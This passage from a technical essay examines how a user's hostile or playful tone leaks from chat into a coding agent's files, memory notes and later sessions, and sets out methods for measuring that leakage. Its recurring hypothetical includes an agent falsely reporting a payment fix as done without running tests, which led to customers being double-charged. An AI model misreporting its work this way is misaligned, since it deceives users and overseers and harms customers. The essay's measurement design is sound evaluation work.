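| Agent | Writing habits, from Ghaleb | Reviewers' comments, from Watanabe and colleagues | Merged |
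|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Short titles, descriptions and commit messages | Little engagement | 82.6% |
| Cursor | Plain descriptions with few bullet points | Largest share of negative comments | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | Long, structured commit messages and the densest code comments | Longest, with the largest share of positive ones | 59.0% |
| Devin | Long commit messages, often in a standard format | Little engagement | 53.8% |
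| GitHub Copilot | Long descriptions | Most per pull request, mainly neutral | 43.0% |

The table doesn't show that brevity gets code accepted. The median time to a decision on Codex's pull requests was 0.02 hours, or about a minute, so in many cases the person who asked for the change probably merged it with little or no review. Watanabe and colleagues warn that the kind of task and each repository's customs could also explain the differences.

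They also describe Codex as the only agent that often uses headers and lists, which seems odd because its descriptions are so short. The reason may be that they counted headers and lists per 1,000 characters, so even a couple of headers give a short description a high rate.

Cursor's results are the most useful for judging tone. Its descriptions contained many polite phrases, yet it received the largest share of negative comments. If the hostile user's agent were Cursor and it ended a pull request with "Sorry about that, please let me know if anything else is wrong", the apology could equally be a response to the abuse or Cursor's usual manner. Only running the same task with a plain-spoken user would help tell which.

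## How stored files carry style into later sessions

Carryover is the effect of one session's style on artifacts that an agent writes in a later session with a neutral user. Suppose the hostile user gets his payment fix on Friday, and on Monday a colleague asks the same agent, in plain language, to raise the limit in `retry_payment` from three attempts to five. Her session starts with an empty conversation, so none of Friday's insults are in the context. If the agent still writes an exasperated code comment, the cause could be its training or something that Friday's session left on disk.

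A user's tone on Friday could carry into Monday's session through an instruction file, a memory file, or the code and documentation that the agent reads. Tone can also carry over within one long session through compaction, in which the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary to free up space.

| Route | When it enters the context | Authority | Who is exposed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
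| Instruction file | Automatically, usually at the start | Standing instructions, which the agent can fail to follow | Everyone who works on the project, if the file is shared |
| Memory file | An index or summary at the start, details when the agent looks them up | Notes about the user and the project | Usually one person on one machine |
| Existing code and documentation | When the agent opens the file | None of its own, but agents try to match it | Everyone who works on the project |
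| Compaction summary | When a long session runs out of room | Takes the place of the conversation | The user in that session |

### Instruction files

Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md file in the folder where the user starts it and any in the folders above. According to Anthropic, it loads those in subfolders only when it works with a file there. If the project has no CLAUDE.md, it reads AGENTS.md by default. Codex assembles its instructions once per run. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it starts with the user's personal file, then adds files from the top of the project down to the current folder, up to a default limit of 32 KiB.

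These rules determine who is exposed to a bad line. Suppose Friday's agent put one in `services/payments/AGENTS.md`. If the colleague starts Codex at the top of the project, Codex won't load that file automatically. If the line were in a `CLAUDE.md` in the same place, Claude Code would load it as soon as it opened the payment code.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex guarantees that the agent will follow its instruction files. Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic says that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. In Codex, files closer to the current folder override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt. According to a guide from the documentation company Mintlify, instructions given in chat always override AGENTS.md. The colleague could therefore override Friday's line, but she would have to know about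 it first, and few people ask an agent not to sound annoyed.

Experiments on instruction files have mostly tested whether they help agents finish tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents ran more tests and used more of a project's own tools when these files were present, but took just as many steps to find the relevant code. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents with no stored notes, agents given the whole AGENTS.md on every turn, and agents that could look up notes in a small wiki. For most of the projects, the wiki also contained more than the AGENTS.md, so comparing the wiki and AGENTS.md groups doesn't isolate the effect of how notes are loaded. A review, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), lists both experiments among the null or conflicting results on the subject.

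The files could change how agents behave without changing task success, for example by leading them to run more tests. Neither experiment appears to have scored tone.

### Memory files

Claude Code's auto memory feature is on by default in local sessions. Claude chooses what to save and writes four kinds of note: facts about the user, feedback (corrections the user made and approaches they approved), project decisions, and pointers to outside information. At the start of each session, it loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file. It opens the detailed notes, which are in separate files, only when they seem relevant. A remark about the user's temper is therefore far more likely to do harm in the index than in a note that Claude seldom opens.

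Codex's memory feature was off by default in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, once a user turns it on, Codex waits until a session has been idle for a while, extracts what seems useful and adds it to later sessions. OpenAI recommends keeping required team rules in AGENTS.md and treating memories as a local aid to recall.

Both products keep these notes on the user's own machine, so the colleague's agent wouldn't normally see them. The hostile user's own agent would, perhaps in a later session when he is in a good mood. Anthropic says that Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until the user or Claude removes them, so a note can outlast the only record of why Claude wrote it.

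### How a mood becomes a standing rule

Suppose that on Friday the agent announced that the fix was finished without having run the retry tests, and the shop then charged another customer twice. The user wrote, "You said it was DONE. Stop wasting my time." This is a complaint about one false report, but it could become a rule for everybody:

1. The agent saves the complaint. It is a correction, so it belongs in a feedback note. Claude Code's users used to save such things themselves with a keyboard shortcut, but Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says that Claude now does so automatically. Nobody has to decide that the outburst deserves keeping.
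2. The note leaves out the circumstances. It says "User is furious, never waste his time", with nothing about the false report.
3. A later session loads the note. It still says that the user *is* furious, though he calmed down over the weekend.
4. Somebody copies the note into the shared instruction file. Anthropic suggests using CLAUDE.md for corrections that a user has had to repeat, which is sensible advice that an angry person could easily follow too literally. Once he commits the file, his colleagues' agents also read that the user is furious, and each may assume that this means the person now typing.

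Anthropic advises teams to put project standards in the shared file and leave personal preferences out, which should prevent the last step if people follow the advice. But they may not check the file very often. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a README for a library of agent skills that contained three inconsistent counts. If nobody corrects a wrong number, a grumpy sentence could also stay in the file for a long time.

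Codex's instructions for writing memories tell the model to record recurring dislikes and to keep the user's exact or nearly exact words when those are concise, according to *Memory Writing Agent*, a copy from about April 2026 that a user posted online. If space is short, the user's preferences usually take priority over notes on procedure. The model is also told not to turn one-off impressions into lasting memories, which should exclude a bad mood on a single day, but the instructions don't specify how often something must recur to count as a pattern.

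The rule about wording has a good purpose, which is to let a later agent check what the user really asked for. It can also preserve the user's temper. The prompt's own example of a good note quotes a user who said "Don't stop until you find out". Applied to the payment fix, the same format might give this (invented) entry:

> when finishing payment fixes, the user corrected: "run the damn tests before you say it's done" -> run the retry tests first

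This is a decent note, despite the "damn". The quotation marks show whose words they are, and the part after the arrow is a clear instruction, without which the note would be poor.

*Memory Over-Personalisation in Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post, offers some weak evidence that compressing memories makes this worse. It cites a study in which memory-compression tools made models more likely to favour stored information about the user over facts. It also argues that compression discards nuance but keeps forceful preferences, much like the second step above. However, the post is a second-hand account of the study, which concerned accuracy rather than tone.

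#### Two notes about the same complaint

The note "run the retry tests before reporting completion" is more specific than "user is furious, never waste his time". An agent could follow the second note by writing shorter messages or asking fewer questions. It could also skip the tests to save time, and so repeat the mistake that made the user furious.

The second note names an action, so anyone can check the session's log to see whether the agent did it. Anthropic asks for specific instructions like this, preferring "Run `npm test` before committing" to "Test your changes". The second note also shows none of the user's mood, so an agent can't copy that mood from it into a comment.

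Still, that one line leaves out things that a later session might need. A fuller note would be:

> Before reporting a payment change as complete, run the retry tests.
> Reason: on 4 December an agent reported a fix as finished while the shop was still charging customers twice.
> Applies to: `retry_payment` and anything that calls it.

The next agent can see from the reason how serious a mistake would be, so it is less likely to drop the rule when the tests are slow. A person can use the date to judge whether the rule is outdated. Without the last line, an agent might run the payment tests after correcting a typo in the README.

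If the user has also asked for shorter progress reports, the memory file should record that preference on its own line. "Stop wasting my time", said once in anger, isn't enough evidence of that preference. A filter on memory writing would have to rewrite angry messages, because deleting the angry sentence would also delete the complaint about the false report.

### Existing code as an example of style

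To change the number of attempts, the colleague's agent has to open `retry_payment`, where Friday's comment, "Stop charging people twice, for fuck's sake", is still above the line that creates the key. The agent has been told to match the code around it, though nobody has told it to write like this. Anthropic used to instruct Claude Code, in its system prompt, to write no comments by default, and at most one short line. For the Claude 5 models, Anthropic replaced this with an instruction to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom", where "its" refers to the surrounding code. Anthropic reports that it removed over 80% of the prompt with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

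The change makes sense and should improve comments in most projects, but it also gives whatever is already in the file more influence over new comments. Under the old rule, an angry comment led to few others like it because the agent wrote so few comments.

Existing text can influence an agent more than an explicit request does. This happened with the Italian function signatures in Afrin and colleagues' experiment and, it seems, with atomic14's old commits. But in both cases the existing text was consistent. A single angry comment in an otherwise plain file is a much weaker example, and the agent can also follow the plain comments around it.

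Documentation can spread a phrase further than a comment can, because agents open READMEs during unrelated work. If Friday's agent wrote "finally handles retries properly" in the README, an agent drafting release notes next month might reuse the phrase without opening the payment code.

### Compaction within a long session

Suppose the hostile user's session continued until it filled the model's context. Anthropic says that Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a structured summary, rereads up to five files, and reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk. Instructions that the user gave only in chat may disappear.

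Summarizing a session could reduce leakage or increase it. The summary will probably omit the actual insults but may keep "user is very frustrated", which will be more prominent on one page than it was among hundreds of messages. A summary can also omit the limits of a request, just as a memory note can omit that the pirate speech was for chat only.

#### What ContextEcho measured

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of style in long coding sessions. It examines whether a model keeps the manner of a helpful programming assistant after hours of work, and whether compaction restores that manner if the model loses it.

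The researchers collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers, 32 from Claude Code and 25 from Codex. The sessions contained 12,210 user messages and 169 compactions. At chosen points, including just before and after compactions, the researchers copied the conversation so far, asked the copy a question and then discarded the copy. This left the original session unchanged, so one question couldn't influence the next. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure.

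There were 25 questions in five groups:

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4 | "Are you a person?" |
| Experience | 8 | "Do you ever get tired?" |
| Preference | 4 | "What's your favorite book?" |
| Relational | 4 | "Are we friends?" |
| Coding-self | 5 | "What kind of code do you find most beautiful?" |

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant) without being shown which kind of text had come before it. Disclaiming preferences scores high, and professing a love of Python scores low. The drift is the average score after filler minus the average after the real session. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 2.95 after filler and 2.57 after the real session, a drift of 0.38.

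Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations on one Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns. They tested nearly all the models at 12 points in the session. The main results use only the five coding-self questions. Seventeen models drifted by at least 0.30. Among the models tested at all 12 points, drift ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of NVIDIA's models. In a later test in September, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 hardly drifted at all.

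Drift can be near zero for different reasons. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 2.6 both after filler and after the session, so it kept its assistant manner. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the session, so it was already talking about its preferences before it had seen any real work.

Compaction made almost no difference to the drift, which changed by an average of −0.03 points over all 169 compactions, too little to matter by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Across the 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first measuring point, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly after that.

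The size of the drift is uncertain. On the full collection, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by 0.165 points according to the main judge, but five judges disagreed on whether the average drift was above or below zero. They did agree on which models drifted more than others.

*ContextEcho* also gives little reason to attribute the change in answers to the user. Sessions in shuffled order and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers about as much as the real history did, so the change seems to come from reading real coding work in general. The study didn't compare hostile users with polite ones.

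#### The reminder that restored the assistant's manner

Ding and colleagues then tried to reverse the drift with a short exchange that they inserted once, just before the question. One message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. Another asks for a bare one-line command and gives an example. With the scripted replies, the whole exchange comes to about 78 tokens. They compared it with other insertions on ten sessions, using Claude Sonnet 5:

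| Inserted text | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Exchanges of the same shape on unrelated topics (three versions) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| The reminder and example | 2.91 |
| The same instructions twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The score was still near the maximum about 100 messages later, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. In a separate test on four Claude models, the reminder worked somewhat better as a user message than as part of the system prompt.

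These scores are impressive but a little circular, since a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally repeat that when asked what code it finds beautiful. On four formatting tasks, such as writing a table with exact column names, the reminder raised the success rate from 82.1% to 90.2%. An unrelated exchange about converting units raised it to 89.4%, so almost any short, orderly exchange might improve formatting about as much.

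All 25 questions test how the assistant talks about itself, and each follows a request to set the coding task aside. They don't measure the style of any file. A model could deny having feelings and still write an angry code comment.

Another of the study's tests is a bit closer to writing code or documents. When asked for a single command with no introduction, four older Claude models broke the rule 18 to 53 percentage points more often after a real session than after filler. But they were answering in chat, without tools. Agents write to files through tool calls, and when models had to choose the next tool call in a session, the session history tended to help because it contained the paths and errors they needed. The researchers scored whether the call was right and didn't examine the tone of any text inside it.

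### How long carryover could last

There are good reasons to expect carryover to fade. The colleague's plain request is the newest message in her agent's context, and Friday's comment is one line among many. A reviewer may have rejected that comment before it reached the main branch. Claude doesn't save a memory in every session, and Codex's prompt includes a procedure for removing notes once no currently selected session supports them.

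Whether the style disappears from the code depends on how agents copy what they read. Suppose a payment module has 20 comments, one of them angry, and each session adds four more. If agents copy styles in proportion to how often they appear, they will add an average of 0.2 angry comments per session, and the expected share will stay at 5%. If they favour the majority style, or if reviewers remove some of the angry comments, the share will fall. It will rise only if the angry comment influences agents more than each plain one does, which could happen because it may be right next to the line they are editing. A steady or falling share seems more likely in a project that people review. A test with a hostile session followed by a neutral one could show which happens.

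A new project has less clean text to dilute the style. Instruction files are hard to dilute in any project, because a line like "never waste his time" stays in effect until somebody deletes it, even if no agent copies it. Claude Code also reloads its main instruction file after a compaction, so a line there remains in effect afterward.

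## How to measure leakage

If the hostile user's agent leaves a rude comment in the payment code, the natural check is to give the same agent the same task in plain language. One such comparison proves little, because an agent's wording varies from run to run even when the request doesn't. A real test needs many tasks, and the agent has to do each one for a neutral user and for a styled user, meaning one who is hostile, joking or playing a role. Leakage is then the difference between two rates:

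> leakage = share of styled runs with a flag − share of neutral runs with a flag

A scorer, either a person or a program, flags a run if anything the agent left in a file is in a register that doesn't suit that file. The scorer doesn't have to work out why the agent wrote it that way. A model that calls every old implementation a mess will do so for neutral users too, so subtracting the rate of flagged runs for neutral users removes that habit from the result.

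### Writing the tasks

Writing the technical content once and pasting it unchanged into the neutral, hostile, joking and role-play versions keeps it equal across them. The payment request already works like this, with each user's style confined to an opening and a closing line. The neutral version should also have an opening and a closing line, such as "I have a request about this project" and "That is the whole request", so that all four are about the same length.

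The extra lines shouldn't tell the agent how to do the work, as "just give me the damn code" does. The pirate prompt's "talk like one" is harder to fix, since a role-play has to start with some instruction. One solution is to run two versions of the pirate prompt, one that adds "in chat only" and one that sets no limit. The experimenter should decide before the first run whether a code comment in pirate speech counts as leakage in the version with no limit.

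A judge model can check that the versions ask for the same thing. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which compares simulated users of coding agents with recorded ones, has its judge assess what a reply asks for separately from how it sounds. When rating style, the judge must treat the two replies "as if both asked for the same thing". Judged the same way, the four versions of a task should match on intent and differ on style.

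Each style needs several wordings, or the experiment may only measure the effect of one joke. Real messages are the best model, because invented messages from hostile users usually have fewer typos. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents through poisoned repositories, illustrates its user styles with sample requests, one of which reads "wehn a new user comes into capy".

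The tasks should also require different kinds of writing. In a random sample of 790 commits by Claude Code, *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that 573 changed source code and 296 changed documentation, so a test with only bug fixes would miss a lot of what agents write. Some tasks should start from an empty folder, where the agent has no existing style to match.

#### Tasks that need style

An agent could score zero for leakage by writing everything in the same flat voice. To catch this, the test needs tasks where plain writing is wrong:

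- The goose's bank needs a funny message for players who can't afford something, with dry code comments beside it.
- A user asks for a changelog in the form of a sea shanty.
- The tests for a profanity filter need real swear words.
- An incident timeline has to quote the client's "this damn thing" exactly.
- A bug fix sits next to an old sardonic comment, which the agent should leave alone.

When a task asks for a particular style, the agent passes if the style appears where the user asked for it and nowhere else. These tasks have their own score and don't count toward the leakage rate, because a flag on a sea shanty that the user requested wouldn't indicate leakage.

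### Running the agent

1. Fix the model, the harness, the system prompt and all settings.
2. Restore the repository to its starting commit in a new folder, install what it needs, and clear the agent's memory.
3. Send one version of the task and let the agent finish.
4. Save the files, commit messages and stored notes in one place and the chat in another.
5. Repeat for every version, several times each, in random order.

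Switching models can by itself change how an agent writes comments. The blog post *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* describes a session in which the developer switched from Claude Fable to Opus 5 halfway through and changed nothing else. Fable had put 11 em-dashes in comments, whereas Opus 5 used double hyphens. If a laboratory ran its hostile tasks before a model update and its neutral ones after it, it could mistake the new model's habits for leakage. Running the tasks in random order guards against this. Changing the whole agent would be even worse, since agents differ in how they write commits and pull requests, as Ghaleb found.

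*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* cloned the repository into a new directory for each coding session and sent a fixed first message. A leakage test also has to reset the agent's memory, because some agents keep memory files outside the repository. If a hostile run saves the note "user is furious" and the next neutral run loads it, the hostile tone can affect the neutral control too, and the measured leakage will probably be too low.

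One message per run is the easiest design to control. Longer sessions need a simulated user, who may give the agent more information in one style than another, for example by complaining at length when hostile. The simulator in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) has useful rules against this. It asks one question per turn and may not invent requirements or use hidden knowledge of the original session.

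Git can produce most of the record. Here `START` stands for the commit the run began from:

```
git add -N .                       # make new files visible to git diff
git diff START                     # the final state of everything changed
git log --format=%B START..HEAD    # full commit messages
```

These commands miss pull request text, memory files and anything Git is set to ignore, so the tester has to copy those separately. The tester should also keep whole commit messages. *Agentic Much?* extracted only the first line of each, which is enough to tell what kind of change a commit makes but could easily miss an apology further down. The scorer should see only the lines the agent added or changed, plus a sample of the surrounding text for context.

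### Deciding what to flag

There are four practical ways to score the files, and they fail on different things.

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Copied swear words | "Properly fix retries, now fully verified" |
| Convergence measure | Shared words and sentence patterns across many files | Apologies, invented pirate talk |
| Blind human raters | Anything a reader would find odd | Small shifts that only show up in bulk |
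| Judge model with a rubric | Much the same as people, in far more files | Small shifts, and whatever the judge misreads |

Searching for words on a list takes little work, and anyone can repeat the count if the rules are as exact as those Vals AI published. The count should be of runs that contain a listed word, rather than of the words themselves, because a couple of runaway runs can contain most of the swearing, as they did for Inkling 2 Small. Each style also needs its own list, and some words will produce many false matches. A list of pirate words that includes "arr" will flag many ordinary programs, because programmers use `arr` as a short name for an array.

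The convergence score that Blevins used on chats is simpler in an experiment, because the tester decides which messages contain the feature. If half the runs have a negation in the user's message and half don't, the score is half the difference between the two rates. Suppose 40% of comments contain a negation when the user's message does and 30% when it doesn't. The overall rate is 35%, so the score is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. This would be evidence of influence, but a comment with a negation can still be a good comment, such as "Do not create a key inside the loop". So convergence is worth reporting separately and shouldn't lead to a flag.

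The other methods should be checked against human ratings. Two raters should judge each file, and they should see any explicit request for style but not know which user the agent had. The blinding can't be complete, since a phrase like "ye scurvy loop" reveals the user's tone. Overall agreement between raters is a poor guide when most files are clean, because two people who each flagged 5% of files at random would agree on 90.5% of them. The tester should instead report how often the raters agree on the files that at least one of them flagged.

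A judge model can read every file, and it needs a separate rubric for each kind, because "sorry" is odd in a commit message and often right in an error string. A starting point might be:

| Artifact | Flag it if | Leave it alone if |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | It jokes or insults instead of saying what the thing does | The name already existed |
| Comment | Its tone makes sense only to someone who saw the chat | It warns bluntly of a real hazard |
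| Error string | A customer would meet a joke, a sneer or a character | It apologises briefly |
| Commit or pull request | It defends the agent or mentions the user's mood | It says plainly that customers were charged twice |
| Documentation | It answers the user in the chat | It calls the reader "you" |
| Stored note | It records a mood, or a style without its limits | It quotes the user and says so |

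The *SWE-WhatIf* judge assesses five aspects of style one at a time (length and detail, tone, sentence form, how the reply refers to things, and typing habits). For each aspect, it briefly describes what each text does before giving a mark from 0 to 2, for a total score out of 10. This method is worth copying because the descriptions give a person something to check, although typing habits matter less in a README than in chat. Measuring leakage requires a yes or no for each run, so the tester should choose the cut-off score in advance.

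Judges have stylistic biases of their own. *The effort halo* reports that Faros audited its own rubric-based judge and found that it gave failed patches higher scores if they were written in certain coding styles. This bias matters most when two models perform about equally well. For a leakage test, this is a reason to measure task success with hidden tests instead of the judge, and to be careful when ranking agents whose leakage rates are close.

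#### False alarms

Many odd words in files belong there. Programs kill child processes and collect zombies, for example, and a simple filter could mistake these terms for violent language. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a related point about toxic review comments: older detectors often rely on fixed keyword lists or trained classifiers, while language models are better at handling emotional language that depends on context. A language model judge should be able to tell that "kill the orphaned children" doesn't express anger.

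Existing project style is harder, because the scorer has to know the project. *ComBeautify* (2026) gives, as an example of what to avoid, a real commit to the Apache web server whose entire message is "Greg was right, I was wrong." But if a project's history were full of such messages, an agent that wrote one would be following the project's style. Showing the scorer a sample of the project's earlier text should prevent most false flags of this kind. The neutral control helps with the rest, since the agent would presumably write the same sort of message for a neutral user.

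The control doesn't correct for quotations, because they are more common in the styled runs. An agent whose user joked "Buy one, pay twice" can quote the joke in an incident report and label it as a quotation, but the neutral user said nothing quotable. If the judge flags labelled quotations, the false alarms will occur mainly in the styled runs and will be counted as leakage after the subtraction.

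### Which tests exist already?

*SweEval* (Patel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will swear when told to, which is different from leakage. The researchers wrote 109 English requests for text such as emails, sales pitches and messages to relatives, then inserted 25 swear words from each of eight languages, making 2,725 prompts per language. Every prompt explicitly told the model to use the swear word. The researchers read the answers by hand and counted an answer as harmful if it completed the task and contained the word.

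Patel and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, including Llama 3 and early versions of Mistral, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. With English swear words, the harmful rate ranged from 19% for Qwen2.5-14B to 72% for the second version of Mistral 7B. The rate was higher for words from the Indian languages, which they think the models understood less well.

None of this is leakage, because the user asked for the swear word. *SweEval* even marks as failures some answers that a leakage test would pass. For example, one of its prompts asks for a complaint from an unhappy customer whose kitchen appliance has broken, and that customer may want a swear word in it.

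Patel and colleagues also report that models swore more often in formal contexts than in informal ones. That conclusion appears to rest on raw counts. The benchmark has 75 formal requests and 34 informal ones, so the formal total would be more than twice as high even if context made no difference. Dividing the English counts by the number of prompts gives 47% for formal requests and 44% for informal ones, and several models swore more in the informal ones. A leakage test can make the same mistake if it compares raw counts of flags in comments and commit messages.

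Newer benchmarks examine the files that agents produce, though "style" usually means coding style. One task in *OmniCode* (2026) requires an agent to fix style violations such as overly complex functions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that comes closer to measuring leakage, because it tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. Its criteria include style and the codebase's own standards. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A second version followed in October 2026.

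A crude comment could well keep an agent's code from being merged under those rules. Neither benchmark seems to vary the user's tone. Jagannathan and Mirchandani did vary it, but they scored correctness and behaviour. Studies of real pull requests, such as that of Watanabe and colleagues, can't isolate the effect of tone, because nobody knows what the agent would have written for a calmer user. The missing test could take tasks as realistic as FrontierCode's and run each one with several users who differ in tone.

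### Working out the leakage rate

Suppose an agent does 200 tasks, each once for a neutral user and once for a hostile one, and a judge model scores all 400 runs. These invented results show how the pairs turned out:

| | Neutral run flagged | Neutral run clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile run flagged | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Hostile run clean | 2 | 164 | 166 |
| Total | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The hostile rate is 34/200 = 17% and the neutral rate is 6/200 = 3%, so leakage is 14 percentage points. The four tasks with flags in both runs cancel out, which means that the same figure comes from the mismatched pairs alone:

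> (30 − 2) / 200 = 0.14

The margin of error also depends on the mismatched pairs. For paired results, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the difference) is approximately:

> √(30 + 2 − (30 − 2)² / 200) / 200 = √28.08 / 200 = 0.0265

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 14 ± 5.2 points, or 8.8 to 19.2. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give 8.3 to 19.7, so pairing narrows the interval only a little here. Pairing would help more if some tasks were flagged regardless of the user.

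Five runs of each version still count as one task, so the tester should work out one difference per task, then calculate the interval from the spread of those 200 differences. Adding tasks is usually a better use of money than adding repeats.

Real leakage may be much rarer than in this example. Suppose 3% of pairs have a flag only in the hostile run and 1% only in the neutral run, so leakage is 2 percentage points. A test would need about 380 pairs to have a 50% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero, and about 780 to have an 80% chance. Finding no flags in a small test is only weak evidence that there is no leakage. If none of 200 hostile runs has a flag, the true rate of flags in such runs could still be as high as 1.5%.

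#### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two figures describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of unsuitable runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of suitable runs that it leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a judge's raw rate with a formula that two researchers proposed in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

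> true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 98%. The bottom line of the formula is 0.90 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.88, and the two rates become:

> hostile: (0.17 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.15 / 0.88 = 17.0%
>
> neutral: (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.01 / 0.88 = 1.1%

The corrected leakage is about 15.9 points, or 14 divided by 0.88. The hostile rate barely changes because the judge's misses and false alarms balance there. The neutral rate falls by more than half because about two thirds of the flags on neutral runs were false alarms. Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.88 gives 10.0 to 21.8 points, but this assumes the judge's accuracy is known exactly.

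People have to label a sample of runs and see how often the judge agrees with them. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten runs of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In a leakage test, most of the labels should go to clean runs, because when nearly everything is clean, a small error in specificity can be as large as the leakage rate.

If the leakage rate is measured per run, the labels must also describe whole runs. A judge with 98% specificity on single comments will wrongly flag at least one comment in 18% of runs that contain ten clean comments, assuming its errors are independent.

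All this assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of run. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail when comparing two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and their raw scores put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

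The judge's specificity could also differ between hostile and neutral runs, for instance if it wrongly flags labelled quotations. Suppose specificity is 98% on neutral runs but only 90% on hostile ones. The corrected hostile rate is then 0.07/0.80 = 8.75%, and estimated leakage drops from 15.9 percentage points to 7.6. If specificity on hostile runs is 84%, the estimate falls to 0.2 points.

Checking the judge separately on each kind of run avoids this but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose people label 100 clean runs and 30 unsuitable ones of each kind, from a separate batch, and again find that the judge is right on 98% of the clean runs and 90% of the unsuitable ones. The estimate stays at 15.9, but the interval widens to between 8.5 and 23.3. Unsuitable neutral runs will be scarce, so the tester may have to write some examples by hand. This does little harm, because the rate for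 neutral runs is so close to zero that the judge's sensitivity hardly affects it.

Fiedler got the best results from a different method, which starts with the human labels for each model and uses the judge's scores only to make the estimates more precise. It still overestimated Gemma's lead on the biology questions, at 14.9 and 13.7 points. He advises making a weaker claim when the judge is inaccurate or much better on one side than the other.

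### The two-session test

Carryover needs a different comparison because the user is always neutral in the session whose files the tester measures. In the first session, the agent fixes the double charge for either a hostile or a neutral user. The tester then saves everything that session left behind, including memory files. With Codex, the tester has to wait until the agent has written its memories before copying them. In the second session, a neutral user starts a new conversation and asks the agent to raise the limit from three attempts to five.

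The judge scores only what the agent wrote in the second session. Carryover is the percentage of second sessions flagged after a hostile first session minus the percentage flagged after a neutral one. If the judge flags 16 of 200 second sessions after hostile users and 6 of 200 after neutral ones, carryover is 8% − 3% = 5 percentage points.

To find out where the style came from, the tester repeats the second session from the saved copies, each time removing one possible source from both the hostile and the neutral copies. Invented results might look like this:

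| What the second session starts with | Carryover |
|---|---|
| Everything the first session left | 5 points |
| Everything except instruction files | 4 points |
| Everything except memory files | 5 points |
| Everything except the first session's comments | 1 point |
| None of these | 0 points |

Comments would be the most likely source here. But removing one source at a time can miss a style that is stored in two places. If "never waste his time" is in both the memory file and the instruction file, deleting either copy may change nothing. Testing all eight combinations of the three sources avoids this problem. With 200 tasks and two kinds of first session, that takes 3,200 second sessions, but the 400 first sessions need to run only once.

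Deleting comments also deletes information, so an agent may write differently because it no longer knows why the key is outside the loop. A better control is a copy of the hostile user's repository in which a person has reworded the unsuitable lines and changed nothing else. The rewording should include commit messages, since agents can read the history. If carryover disappears with that copy, the wording was responsible.

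Researchers can then run more neutral sessions to see whether the style fades. To test compaction, they can vary the design by copying a long session at a chosen point, as *ContextEcho* does. One copy continues with the full history and the other with a summary of it, and the scorer compares the files that each copy writes next.

### Reporting the results

A single overall score would be misleading, because the results don't all have the same meaning.

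| Result | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Chat adaptation | Share of runs in which the replies take on the style, styled minus neutral |
| Artifact leakage | Share of runs with a flag, styled minus neutral |
| Carryover | Share of second sessions with a flag, after a styled session minus after a neutral one |
| Task success | Share of runs that pass hidden tests, for each kind of user |
| Requested style | Share of the style tasks that the agent got right |

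It is fine for an agent to adapt to the user's tone in chat. An agent that talks like a pirate in chat but writes a plain commit message has done well. Averaging the first two rows would nevertheless rank it below an agent that is stiff in chat and slightly rude in files.

The tester should also report leakage separately for each combination of style and kind of artifact. Three styles and nine kinds of artifact make 27 comparisons, and one or two of the 95% confidence intervals would probably exclude zero by chance even if there were no leakage. The tester should therefore name the main comparison before running anything.

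Runs that fail the hidden tests should stay in the leakage figures. An agent may be most apologetic when it hasn't fixed the bug, so leaving out failures could leave out much of the leakage. The report should also include how much the agent wrote. If the agent writes half as many comments for hostile users, fewer of their runs will contain a rude one, and leakage will look smaller even if each comment is just as likely to be rude.

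## Preventing leakage and cleaning up after it

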